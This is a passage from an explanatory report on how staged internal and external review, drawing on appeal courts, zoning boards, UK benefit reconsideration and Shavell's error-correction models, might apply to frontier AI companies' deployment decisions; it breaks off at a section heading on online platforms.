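# Staged internal and external review of frontier AI deployment decisions

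## What staged review means, and who decides on a model's release today

Staged review divides a decision between people who do different jobs. One person or body first decides the whole question on evidence and writes down the reasons. Only then may someone else re-examine the decision. Courts work this way, as do many public offices that grant permits and licences.

The same division could apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the companies that build these models also decide when to put them into use. But if someone outside a company thinks it was wrong to approve and release a model, there is mostly nowhere to look up what the company should have done internally before the release, or who may now act on the objection. A landowner in New York whose building inspector refuses her a permit can look up the equivalent steps for her case.

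### How courts divide the work

In U.S. federal courts, the trial comes first. Witnesses testify, and a judge or jury decides who is guilty or liable. A judge who decides a case without a jury must also explain the result. For example, the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 52. Findings and Conclusions by the Court; Judgment on Partial Findings* requires the court to find the facts and state its conclusions of law separately.

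The losing side may then appeal to a second court, which does much less than the first. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public website, three judges read each side's written argument, often listen to the lawyers for about 15 minutes a side, and ask whether the trial was fair and whether the trial court applied the right law correctly. They do not retry the case, hear witnesses or take new evidence.

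Appeal courts also keep the law consistent. A ruling by a federal court of appeals binds the lower courts in its region, so it also settles the rule for later cases there. If two appeal courts read the same law differently, the Supreme Court may take a case to resolve the difference. The courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year, according to U.S. Courts, while the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100. Because the first appeal is final for nearly everyone who appeals, and the trial is final for everyone else, getting the first decision right matters most.

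In American criminal trials, a defendant may appeal a guilty verdict, but the government may not appeal an acquittal, as U.S. Courts' *Appeals* notes. The rules on who may appeal therefore determine which kind of mistake can be reviewed, in this case wrongful convictions.

### The vocabulary, by way of a building permit

A permit office is in some ways a better analogy than a trial, because the first decision-maker is an official handling an application, whose role is closer to that of an executive approving a model than a judge's is. Suppose a landowner applies to build a shop on a plot zoned for houses, and the inspector refuses. In New York, she can then appeal to the local zoning board of appeals. The New York Department of State's guide to these boards, *Zoning Board of Appeals* (2005), covers nearly every term needed for the rest of the subject.

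The inspector's refusal is the **first-instance decision**, meaning the first full decision on the question, based on evidence and open to review at later stages. Without one, the board has nothing to review. In one New York case, an inspector would not decide either way, and the court held that the board had no right to hear the matter. The applicant's remedy was to ask a court to make the inspector decide. In another case, the parties asked the board to rule on what the ordinance meant without first applying for a permit, and the court declared the board's findings void.

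An **appeal** is a review by an outside body that can change or cancel the decision, at the request of someone entitled to ask for it. The landowner has 60 days to appeal after the inspector files the refusal. She can argue that the inspector misread the zoning law, or she can ask for a variance, which is an exemption for her plot. The inspector must send the board the **record**, which is the evidence and papers behind the refusal, and the board adds what it learns at its own hearing. Board members often know the street, but they may use that knowledge only if they write it into the record. A court may overturn the decision if it finds that they relied on anything they left out.

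The right to bring an appeal is called **standing**. New York gives it to any "person aggrieved", a phrase the statutes leave the courts to define. If the inspector had granted the permit, the neighbours might well have qualified. Residents a mile and a half from a proposed guest house did not, however strongly they cared about zoning, and neither does a business rival whose only complaint is the competition. In San Francisco, any person or group may appeal, according to the San Francisco Board of Appeals' *Board of Appeals FAQ's*, but most permits that add housing and date from after January 1, 2024 probably can't be appealed.

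The **standard of review** is how far the reviewer defers to the first decision. New York's zoning boards do not defer at all. They review the facts again and decide as if they were the inspector. The San Francisco board also starts afresh in most cases, but it must usually accept the Zoning Administrator's decisions unless it finds an error or an abuse of discretion. A court that later reviews a New York board's decision considers only whether substantial evidence in the record supports it.

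The **burden of proof** determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Here the landowner would lose, because she has to bring "dollars and cents" proof that the zoning causes her hardship if she wants a variance for her shop on that ground. Voting rules can have a similar effect. An appeal in San Francisco generally needs four votes out of five, so if the board splits three to two in favour of the person appealing, the original decision stands.

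A **stay** suspends a decision while it is under review. In New York, an appeal automatically triggers one, and courts have mostly understood it to restore the position before the disputed decision. A builder therefore has to stop work when neighbours appeal against a new permit, but may continue when appealing against the inspector's revocation of a permit. A stay doesn't help our landowner, because she had no permit before the refusal either. The inspector can prevent the automatic stay by certifying that it would put life or property in imminent peril.

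A reviewer who cannot tell whether a decision was right may send it back to the first decision-maker to decide again, which lawyers call a **remand**. Missing reasons are a common cause. One New York board granted a variance by passing a bare resolution, and the court returned the case because it had no findings to review. Another board listed findings that largely repeated the wording of the ordinance. They stated that the applicant met the requirements but did not explain why, which the court wanted to know.

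The last term is **exhaustion**, the rule that a person must use the remedies inside an organisation or agency before going to an outside body. The landowner must take her zoning dispute with the inspector to the board before she can go to court, and once the board files its decision she has 30 days to sue. LSU Law's *Exhaustion of Remedies* gives two reasons for the rule. The agency gets a chance to fix the problem, and if it doesn't, the record it has built will help the court. If a person skips this step, the court will usually dismiss the case. Even if the court hears it, a party who withheld evidence from the agency may not be allowed to use that evidence.

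### What a company decides when it deploys a model

A deployment decision is a decision to put a model into use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the developer should first assess the risk, then add safeguards and reassess until the risk is acceptable. If it never becomes acceptable, the developer should halt the deployment, or recall the model if it has already been released.

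AI deployment has three levels of use, and a company can decide on each separately, so a model need not have a single release date.

The first is internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff and systems use the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and they expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first. In April 2025 they judged that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". A year later, Ziosi and colleagues found that far less was still known about how companies make these decisions than about how they make decisions on public deployment. Existing and proposed laws may cover internal deployment. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and concluded that in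 most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, though a court might disagree.

The second level is limited access for selected outsiders. Mondaq's *License To Model* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, decided its new Mythos model was too dangerous for the public and let only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it. The third level is general release, which came in June, when Anthropic put out a version with added safeguards under the name Fable 5. Approval at one level does not carry over to the next, because a model that is safe enough for a few dozen security firms may be unsafe for the public. Even a model that is never released may do damage from inside the company.

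Whether a company can withdraw a model depends on how it released the model. Most customers of a hosted model send their requests to computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can cut them off. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer within days of releasing Fable 5, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported. According to Mondaq, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Withdrawal prevents further use of a hosted model but doesn't undo what users have already done with it.

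A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Once they are published, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass on copies. The developer can take down its own download page but can't disable the copies. A stay is therefore useful for published weights only before publication, whereas for a hosted model it is useful at any point in the review. If an appeal succeeded a month after the weights were published, it would at most change the company's next decision.

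### Who is involved

The company's executives normally approve the release. A safety committee, if there is one, examines the evidence and either advises the executives or signs off. The board of directors oversees the executives and can overrule them. An outside evaluator tests the model or checks the company's evidence, but usually cannot stop the release. A statute may allow a government agency to order a halt, and a court decides whether the agency or the company has followed the law.

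A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress connects the last three. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then block a model only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The draft is early and is one of several competing proposals.

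### Who decides first

These people and bodies can act in two different orders. In an agency-first system, the developer applies, a public agency decides, and a developer who loses can appeal. The landowner is in this position. She has to wait for the inspector's decision, but if it is a refusal, it is clear who made it, when, and who objects to it. In a developer-first system, the company approves its own model, and others may object afterwards if they find out in time and if some body has the power to hear them.

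Frontier AI companies decide whether to release their own models, largely under standards they set themselves, as if landowners issued their own building permits. The companies rely on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but Ziosi and colleagues report that they apply these thresholds in different ways. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers must meet it.

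Developer-first is the usual order now, certainly in the United States. In *United States*, a lawyer's survey from autumn 2026, Tam describes a largely voluntary federal approach and unpassed bills in Congress on pre-deployment evaluation and on suspending dangerous systems. The states have gone further, but with different kinds of requirements. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. None of the state duties Tam lists makes a release depend on a permit or lets a member of the public appeal against a release. The European rules that Ziosi and colleagues cite require companies to explain in a report on the model why they are going ahead, but leave the decision to them.

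The summer of 2026 doesn't fit this account well, because the process for the strongest models looked a lot like an agency deciding first. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, thezvi quoted a press report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer.

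It was only a limited version of it, though. Anthropic's models were already on the market when the order came, so the developer had decided first and the state had overruled it. Transformer, which called the result a licensing regime, noted that the government had acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for what is too dangerous to release. A developer then has no test to meet and little to argue on appeal. The government later set up a nominally voluntary pre-release review. In October, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* that the administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight. The November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress, but on December 1 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still could not tell what shape federal AI policy would take. For now, an American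 developer makes the first decision itself, but the government may step in before or after the release, and the chance of that is hard to estimate.

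## Whether to require a first decision before any outside review

If frontier AI followed the same order as the landowner's permit case, a company could make its decision, and perhaps complete its internal review, before any outsider could challenge a release. Whether that is wise depends on how many mistakes the later stages catch and how much damage those mistakes do before they are caught.

### Why the order might help

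The first decision-maker usually has most of the information. A developer has the model, the test results and the people who ran the tests. An outside body that reviewed first would need to gather all of this before it could judge a release. If the developer decides first and gives written reasons, the outside body can start from that record.

Requiring the company to decide first can settle some disputes without outside review. An objector may learn from the company's reasons that it did run the test she feared it had skipped. Or she may be right, and the company can correct its mistake within days. The remaining disputes are easier to review because the objector can challenge a particular decision. She can complain, for example, that the company never tested whether users could get around the safeguards, which a reviewer can check much more easily than a general complaint that the model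 is dangerous.

These are reasons to make the first decision before the review, but they don't show that a review is worth paying for when the same money could go toward improving the first decision.

### Appeals as a way of finding mistakes

The law-and-economics scholar Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a state that wants fewer wrong verdicts would set up a second court instead of hiring better trial judges or holding longer trials. His answer was that the people who lose often know whether the decision was wrong. If they appeal mostly when it was, the second court hears only a small number of cases, which include many of the mistakes. Better trials would cost more in every case. This is also why the law lets the losing side start an appeal instead of leaving the higher court to pick cases.

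The argument works only if people who lost wrongly appeal more often than people who lost rightly. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, shows how the cost of appealing can bring this about. Suppose that winning an appeal is worth $100,000, and that the appeal court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 30% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $80,000 on average to someone who lost wrongly and $30,000 to someone who lost rightly. If appealing costs $50,000, only people who lost wrongly will appeal. If it costs $10,000, everyone who lost will appeal, but the state can deter those who lost rightly by adding a $40,000 fee. If it costs $100,000, nobody will appeal unless the state offers a subsidy.

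Real appeals sort people less neatly, and a short formula can allow for that. Let p be the share of first decisions that are wrong. Someone appeals against a wrong decision with probability a, and the reviewer then corrects it with probability q. So review corrects a fraction aq of the wrong decisions and leaves p(1 − aq) of all decisions wrong. It also creates some new mistakes. Someone appeals against a right decision with probability b, and the reviewer wrongly reverses it with probability r, which adds (1 − p)br. The share of decisions still wrong after review is therefore:

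p(1 − aq) + (1 − p)br

In Shavell's basic model, everyone who receives a wrong decision appeals and nobody else does, so a is 1, b is 0, and the formula simplifies to p(1 − q).

As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 first decisions are wrong (p = 0.10). If 80 of those are appealed (a = 0.8) and the reviewer corrects 56 of them (q = 0.7), 44 remain wrong. If 90 of the 900 right decisions are also appealed (b = 0.1), and the reviewer wrongly reverses 9 of them (r = 0.1), the total is 53 wrong decisions. The error rate falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the reviewer hears only 170 cases.

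The benefit would disappear if people appealed against right decisions as often as against wrong ones. With b also at 0.8, the reviewer would still correct 56 mistakes but would make 72 new ones. The share of wrong decisions would rise to 11.6%, which is worse than having no review. In general, review reduces mistakes only if paq is larger than (1 − p)br.

### When the reviewer sees only the first decision-maker's evidence

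Appeal courts normally consider only the trial record, and Shavell gives an unusual reason for this. If mostly people with wrong decisions appeal, a judge could treat the appeal itself as evidence of an error. But if judges reversed every decision on that basis, everyone who lost would appeal, and appeals would no longer separate wrong decisions from correct ones. Restricting judges to the record stops them from drawing this inference. Edward Schwartz criticised the model for assuming that judges would ignore such an obvious clue. Shavell (1996) replied in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* that he did not see this as a problem.

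For a model release, sticking to the record may cost a lot. A reviewer who sees only the company's file can notice that the company misread a test result or applied the wrong threshold. She can't notice what a test would have found if the company never ran it. The more mistakes there are of that second sort, the lower q falls. With the other values as before, the results are:

| Chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision (q) | Decisions still wrong after review |
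|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.7% |
| 0.2 | 9.3% |
| 0.1 | 10.1% |

In this example, review does more harm than good when q is below about 0.11. A reviewer of AI releases therefore probably needs the power to ask for new tests. This power need not disrupt the sorting, as long as the reviewer doesn't treat the objection itself as evidence that the company was wrong.

### What a correction is worth

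Even a review that catches most mistakes may cost too much. In Shavell's example, a mistake does $500,000 of harm, an appeal costs society $150,000, and the court reverses 80% of mistakes. The appeal halves the expected cost of a mistake, from $500,000 to $250,000 ($150,000 for the appeal plus a fifth of the harm). But if the harm were small enough, the appeal would cost more than it saved. Some legal systems, including those of France and Italy, don't allow appeals when the amount at stake is below a threshold.

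Shavell concludes that the state should spend less on accurate trials than it otherwise would, because an appeal court will catch some of the mistakes. A company that reasoned the same way would cut back its own checks because outsiders would review its decision later. That would make sense only if the outsiders could examine the decision and reverse it.

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues, however, that the threat of an appeal improves first decisions. He argues that when decision-makers can foresee which decisions would provoke an appeal, they decide properly and nobody appeals, which avoids the expense of appeals. But the threat only works if the reviewer reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones and the decision-maker minds being reversed. A developer that profits from the release may not mind.

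### The case against

The obvious objection is delay, because every stage takes time. If the company has to wait for the review, it loses sales and its customers go without the model, but releasing the model during the review exposes the public to its risks.

The delay also makes a correction worth less than Shavell's figures imply, because they assume that a reversal undoes all the harm. Suppose half of the $500,000 in harm happens before the appeal court rules. A successful appeal then saves only $250,000, and the expected cost of a mistake rises from $250,000 to $450,000, close to the $500,000 cost with no appeal. If all the harm happens before the ruling, the appeal only adds its own $150,000 cost. Publishing model weights is close to this last case, since the developer can't recall the copies.

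Reviewers may also lean towards the first answer, which is called anchoring. Someone who reads a confident explanation before looking at the evidence may find it hard to imagine a different result. Anchoring would make a reviewer less likely to correct wrong decisions, but also less likely to reverse right ones. If it halved both q and r in the invented example, about 7.7% of decisions would stay wrong.

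People also give up, because they run out of time or money or take the first refusal as a sign that they can't win. If half of those who would have appealed against a wrong decision gave up, *a* would fall to 0.4 and 8.1% of decisions would stay wrong. It is hard to measure from outside how many people give up, because a person who drops out looks the same in the statistics as one who accepted a correct decision.

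### Mandatory reconsideration in the UK

British benefit claims are a large-scale test of one part of this, a compulsory internal review before an outside appeal. Since 2013, a claimant who disputes a decision by the Department for Work and Pensions has had to ask the department for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing to the independent First-tier Tribunal.

The High Court's *Connor v SSWP* (2020) describes how a claimant challenges a decision. The claimant has a month to ask the department to reconsider, and can ask for written reasons if the decision letter didn't include them. Once the department has answered, the claimant has another month to appeal. Before reconsideration was required, claimants could appeal at once, and the department commonly reconsidered the case while the appeal was pending. The government made the change to settle more disputes internally and save the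 tribunal's time.

DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows cases through all the stages for one benefit, usually known as PIP, which helps with the extra costs of long-term disability. These are the results for decisions that followed an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025:

| | New claims and transfers from the older benefit | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
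| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which the department gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Decisions overturned, out of those that reached a hearing | 65% | 80% |

Claimants' success rate at the tribunal has stayed high. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that claimants won 67% of PIP hearings and 60% of all social security hearings in April to June 2026.

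Of the 3.6 million initial PIP decisions, claimants appealed against 7%, and the tribunal overturned 3% at a hearing. The people who reach a hearing are a selected group, much as Shavell would expect, so their success rate there doesn't mean that the department gets two thirds of all its decisions wrong. In the invented example above, only 10% of decisions were wrong but 38% of appeals succeeded. The tribunal may also hear evidence that the department never had, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the department misjudged the evidence it did have.

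Reconsideration still compares poorly with appeal. By the department's rounded figures, reconsideration and tribunal hearings each changed roughly 100,000 initial decisions, but about three times as many cases went through reconsideration as went on to appeal.

The appeals that ended before a hearing are more informative. The department had already reconsidered its decision and either kept it or changed it by less than the claimant wanted. In nearly half of the appeals about existing awards, it looked again after the claimant appealed and gave way before a hearing. Some of these changes may be due to new evidence, and others to staff taking more care with a hearing ahead or to a reconsideration that relied too heavily on the original decision. The statistics can't separate these explanations, but in each of them the compulsory reconsideration missed something that an outside appeal then brought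 out.

Reconsideration seems to work better when the reviewer gets new evidence. In 2019 the department began contacting claimants at this stage to ask for more evidence, and the share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. This was not a controlled trial, and the rate had fallen back to 26% in the quarter ending April 2026. But the 2019 rise fits the formula, in which q depends on what the reviewer sees. The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Decision making and mandatory reconsideration* took a similarly conditional view in 2016. The committee's chair, Paul Gray, said the procedure could improve dispute resolution if "properly conducted".

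### The people who stop

Only 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial PIP decisions led to an appeal, and 16% changed the award. So at least half of the people who asked for reconsideration got no change and had not appealed by March 2026, though a few of the most recent may still appeal.

Nobody knows how many of them had a good case. Some will have accepted the department's explanation, which is what an internal stage is for. Applying the tribunal's 65% to them would be wrong, because people with stronger cases are probably more likely to carry on. But even a small share of good cases could matter.

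The invented example shows why. Of the 100 wrong decisions, 80 went straight to the outside reviewer, who corrected 56. If a compulsory internal review came first and corrected a fifth of the 80, or 16, then 64 people would still have a wrong decision. If half of them gave up, the outside reviewer would see 32 cases and correct about 22. The total would be 38 corrections, 18 fewer than without the internal review. To get back to 56, nearly nine in ten of the people whom the internal review turned down would have to continue to the outside reviewer.

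The United States has argued about the same step for decades. Disability claimants there normally go through a reconsideration before they can see a judge, but from 1999 ten states ran a pilot that let claimants skip it (Social Security Advisory Board, 2020). The government has since restored the step in those states. According to *SSA's Reconsideration Level of Appeal* (2020), the Social Security Administration estimated that this would yield $3.9 billion in programme savings over ten years. The savings count in favour of the step if they come from settling weak claims sooner, and against it if they come from people abandoning good claims, but the estimate doesn't separate the two.

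The Empire Justice Center, a New York group that advocates for claimants, supports its case against reconsideration with figures showing that claimants succeed in 16% of reconsiderations and 50% of hearings before a judge. Its figures also show that the step adds eight months on average. As in Britain, the people who reach a judge are a selected group, so the gap between the two success rates overstates how many mistakes go uncorrected at reconsideration. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would make reconsideration optional.

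Success rates also vary widely with the kind of decision. In July 2026, according to the monthly caseload report of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal (ART, 2026), the original decision changed in 26% of applications about child support, 48% of those about migration as a whole and 76% of those about graduate and training visas. The report covers only the outside stage, so it can't show how many mistakes the agencies had already corrected themselves. The range suggests that no single reversal rate is normal, and that a rate from benefits or visas would be a poor estimate of the rate for AI releases.

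### Connor and the right to reach a court

Michael Connor received Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. In October 2018 the department decided he was too fit to qualify for it, although he had won a tribunal appeal on the same question two years earlier. He asked the department to reconsider. Staff misfiled his letter as unclassified post, found it four months later and refused to change the decision.

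Connor could not appeal during those months, and the law set no deadline for the department's answer. He also received no ESA, which the department would have paid until the tribunal ruled if he had been able to appeal at once. Other benefits roughly made up for the lost money, but he represented himself in the High Court and asked it to declare the compulsory step unlawful.

Connor won on the narrow point that the step was disproportionate for people in his position. Mr Justice Swift found that it did not abolish the right to a tribunal, since the department had to answer eventually and the claimant could then appeal. But it did restrict that right, which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects, so it had to be proportionate. The judge accepted that the step had a legitimate purpose and usually caused only a short delay, and that claimants who won at this stage got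 their money sooner. However, claimants like Connor had to wait and also went without a payment that they would have received during an appeal. The department could not explain this difference, even when the judge gave it a second chance after the hearing.

His declaration covered only ESA claimants entitled to payment during an appeal. The department did not challenge it, and a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* that these claimants could now go straight to the tribunal. Other claimants still had to ask for reconsideration first.

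The Child Poverty Action Group's guide *ESA* notes that many people without ESA during reconsideration had claimed universal credit instead, and so permanently lost their income-related ESA, even if they later won their case.

The High Court also recalled a 2017 case about claimants who had asked for reconsideration too late. The department argued that if it refused to consider a late request, the claimant had no right of appeal. This would have let the department decide who could appeal against it. The Upper Tribunal avoided that result only by reading the regulation generously. An AI company that runs a compulsory internal review could gain the same power by never finishing the review.

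Delays also persist. Swift found the department's evidence on timing "not entirely comforting" when the median reconsideration took between 11 and 16 days. In April 2026 the median reconsideration for new PIP claims took 43 days, down from 79 a quarter earlier. Social security cases that the tribunal closed between April and June 2026 took 37 weeks on average, and another 129,000 cases were still open.

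### Three other arrangements

One alternative is **outside approval from the start**, an agency-first system for every model. This prevents harm that a later appeal can't undo, but it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. It also gives up Shavell's saving, which comes from hearing only the disputed cases. That saving is decisive for benefits, because no tribunal could hold 3.6 million hearings in five years. Frontier developers make far fewer major releases, each with much more at stake, so an outside body could plausibly examine all of them. It could hardly approve every small update or new internal use. The outside body will make mistakes too, so developers would still need a way to appeal refusals.

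**Parallel review** would have outside evaluators examine the model while the company makes its own assessment. Each side could write down its conclusion before seeing the other's, which would remove most of the anchoring and much of the delay. But the outsiders would spend time on easy cases and might test a version that the company then changes. They would also have no defined dispute to settle, and if the two sides disagreed, some rule would have to determine who prevails. Before 2013, Britain had a form of parallel review in which the department reconsidered cases that were already on their way to the tribunal. The department can still do this, and it gives way before a hearing in many appeals, which suggests that internal correction doesn't need a compulsory stage of its own.

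**Review only after an incident** takes the least work, because outsiders spend little time on sound decisions. They also have evidence of what the model did in use. But someone must first notice the harm and trace it to the model, and by then any correction is too late for the people already harmed. This approach can also miss bad decisions that happened to cause no visible incident. It seems acceptable for minor changes to a hosted model, which the developer can reverse within hours, but reckless for a release that could do serious damage the first time it goes wrong.

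The British evidence counts against a compulsory internal appeal more than against a compulsory first decision. A company has to decide before it releases a model, so requiring a proper written decision adds little delay, and without one the reviewer has nothing definite to examine. An internal appeal adds a delay that the company controls, and some objectors give up at that stage. For a hosted model, outsiders could appeal as soon as the company decides, and the company could reconsider while the appeal is under way. If a company put a model into use without writing anything down, the release itself would have to count as the decision, because otherwise the company could avoid review by keeping no record. For published weights, the outside review would have to take place between the company's decision and the release.

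## What changes when the developer decides first

Shavell's argument for appeals depends on a losing party that has a reason to challenge a wrong decision. When an AI company approves its own model, the company is the only party, and it has no reason to appeal because it got the decision it wanted.

### How an approval differs from a judgment

A developer has a financial interest in deploying its models because it earns money only from those it puts into use, including models it uses internally and never sells. Stix and colleagues point out that a company can use its strongest systems for AI research, where skilled people are scarcest, and that this helps the leading company extend its lead. A disaster would hurt the company too, but much of the harm from a large cyberattack, for example, would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. A risk that makes sense for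 the company may therefore not make sense for everyone else.

When the developer decides first, nobody has the job of arguing against release. In a trial, each party looks for weaknesses in the other's evidence because it may lose if it doesn't. The people who argue against releasing a model mostly work for the company, and the executives they are trying to persuade set their pay and can end the discussion. Companies have safeguards against this, but protecting an employee's right to object does not give that employee an opposing party's incentive to win.

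The people who bear the risk get no notice when a company approves a model. A patient whose hospital's computers might be disabled by an AI-assisted attack may read about a public release in the news, but she can't know that she in particular is in danger. Even if she did, she would probably lack standing to sue, because her complaint would be no different from everyone else's. She may never hear of an internal deployment, and Stix and colleagues think that some of the most advanced systems may only ever be used inside the company.

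The developer also controls the evidence. It chooses the tests, keeps the results and decides how much to publish. A party to an American lawsuit can force the other side to hand over documents before the trial, but a worried outsider has no lawsuit and so can't demand them. She can experiment with the public version of a model, but she can't try the version without safeguards or read any messages in which staff discussed dropping a test.

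When a company approves a model, the decision takes effect at once. People may be using the model within the hour, so any appeal starts after the risk has begun. By contrast, when a building inspector refuses a permit, the plot stays as it is while the landowner appeals.

A developer will not appeal against its own decisions. If it wrongly holds back a safe model, though, it loses sales and so has a reason to reconsider. The mistakes that nobody challenges are therefore mostly wrong approvals. The American bar on appeals against acquittals is also one-sided, but it protects defendants from a much stronger opponent, whereas this imbalance favours the party that already has the power and the information.

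### When objectors can't tell good approvals from bad ones

The error formula shows how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that 100 of 1,000 approvals are wrong, and that a reviewer corrects 70% of the wrong ones that reach her and wrongly reverses 10% of the right ones. This time the objectors are outsiders who know too little to tell the difference, so they challenge 5% of each (a = b = 0.05). The reviewer sees 5 wrong approvals and corrects 3.5 of them on average. She also sees 45 right ones and wrongly reverses 4.5. The share of decisions still wrong is:

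0.10 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.7) + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0965 + 0.0045 = 10.1%

Without any review, the error rate would have been 10%. The reviewer is the same one who cut the error rate to 5.3% in the earlier example, so the difference between the two examples comes entirely from who brings the cases.

With these values, outsiders would only need to challenge wrong approvals about 1.3 times as often as right ones for review to reduce mistakes. If they learned enough to challenge half of the wrong approvals, and still only 5% of the right ones, just under 7% of decisions would stay wrong.

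The formula also counts a dangerous model on the market and a safe model kept off it as one mistake each. If the dangerous one does ten times as much harm, correcting 3.5 wrong approvals far outweighs making 4.5 wrong reversals. But a reviewer could get the same benefit by picking 50 approvals at random, so Shavell's saving, which depends on the losers sorting the cases, is lost.

### The rule against judging one's own cause

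An old legal objection to this arrangement is that nobody should judge their own cause. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), the English judge Edward Coke complained that the London College of Physicians could fine doctors who practised without its licence and keep half the money. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), an American mayor tried people for alcohol offences and collected a fee only if he convicted them, which came to $12 in Tumey's case. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Tumey had a right to an impartial judge, however strong the evidence against him.

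Like the mayor, a developer has a financial stake in its own decision, but it gains from approving a model rather than from convicting a defendant. The legal rule doesn't bind developers, because it applies to courts and public bodies, and private companies routinely judge their own products. American carmakers, for example, certify their own new cars as meeting federal safety standards.

The usual defence of letting the developer decide first is that nobody else knows enough to do so. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued more generally in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that impartiality is one aim among several, and that constitutions often give some of it up for expertise or other benefits. Legislators set their own pay, for instance, and some agencies both bring cases and judge them.

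This is a good reason for the developer to decide first, but not for it to make the final decision. A company can share its knowledge with an outside reviewer by handing over test results and lending its engineers, but it has no similar way to hand over its financial interest.

Courts have disagreed about whether a fair review can make up for a first decision that was not impartial. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), another case about an Ohio mayor's court, the US Supreme Court held that a completely new trial later was not enough, and that the defendant was entitled to a neutral judge from the start. The European Court of Human Rights was less strict in *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), in which a planning inspector had upheld an order to demolish two buildings. The inspector was not independent, because the government could remove him from the case while its own policies were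 at issue, but the court held that the landowner's right to appeal to the High Court was sufficient.

The European answer suits AI better, since hardly anyone wants to stop companies from assessing their own models. But the Strasbourg judges accepted that the High Court could examine only a limited range of mistakes in Bryan's case partly because the inspector had already held a proper hearing, where Bryan could put his side. A developer's approval involves no such hearing, so the later review would have to be much more thorough.

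### Private first decisions in other fields

In AI, as in some other fields, a company decides first about something that may hurt other people, and those people do not always find out.

| Field | What the company decides | Who suffers from a wrong decision | Do they know about the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | Whether to pay a claim | The patient | Yes |
| Online platforms | Whether to remove a post | The author, or people the post harms | The author does, and so does anyone who reported the post |
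| Nuclear power | Whether a change to the plant needs the regulator's approval | People near the plant | Rarely |
| Aircraft | Whether parts of a design meet the safety rules | Passengers and crew | No |
| Frontier AI | Whether to put a model into use | Possibly anyone | Seldom in time |

### Health insurers

An American health insurer decides whether to pay for treatment and saves money when it refuses. A patient can appeal to the insurer itself and then, for certain kinds of claim, to an independent reviewer whose decision binds the insurer. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts how many people use these rights in plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal website for people who buy their own insurance. These are the figures for claims from doctors and hospitals in the insurers' networks:

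| Stage | Claims in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Insurer denied the claim | about 85 million |
| Patient appealed to the insurer | at least 262,982 |
| Insurer upheld its denial | 165,863 |
| Patient appealed to an independent reviewer | at least 5,881 |

Patients appealed fewer than 1% of denials, and roughly one denial in 14,000 reached an independent reviewer. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, although the printed counts give 63%. The share was 56% a year earlier, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*.

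Most of the 85 million denials were probably not worth fighting. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. In Axios' *ACA insurers deny 20% of claims* (2025), a spokesman for the insurers' trade body says that plans approve most claims and that patients can always appeal. But in a 2023 survey, only 34% of people with marketplace insurance thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert.

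So most people don't appeal, even when they know about the refusal, have money at stake and have the right to appeal. Anyone designing appeals for AI deployment decisions should expect the public to appeal even less often.

KFF also couldn't calculate the most useful number, which is how often independent reviewers overturned the insurers, because the government withholds counts below ten. Withholding small counts would be a fatal flaw in AI, where the number of appeals will always be small. The government has not used the denial figures to oversee insurers either.

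### Online platforms

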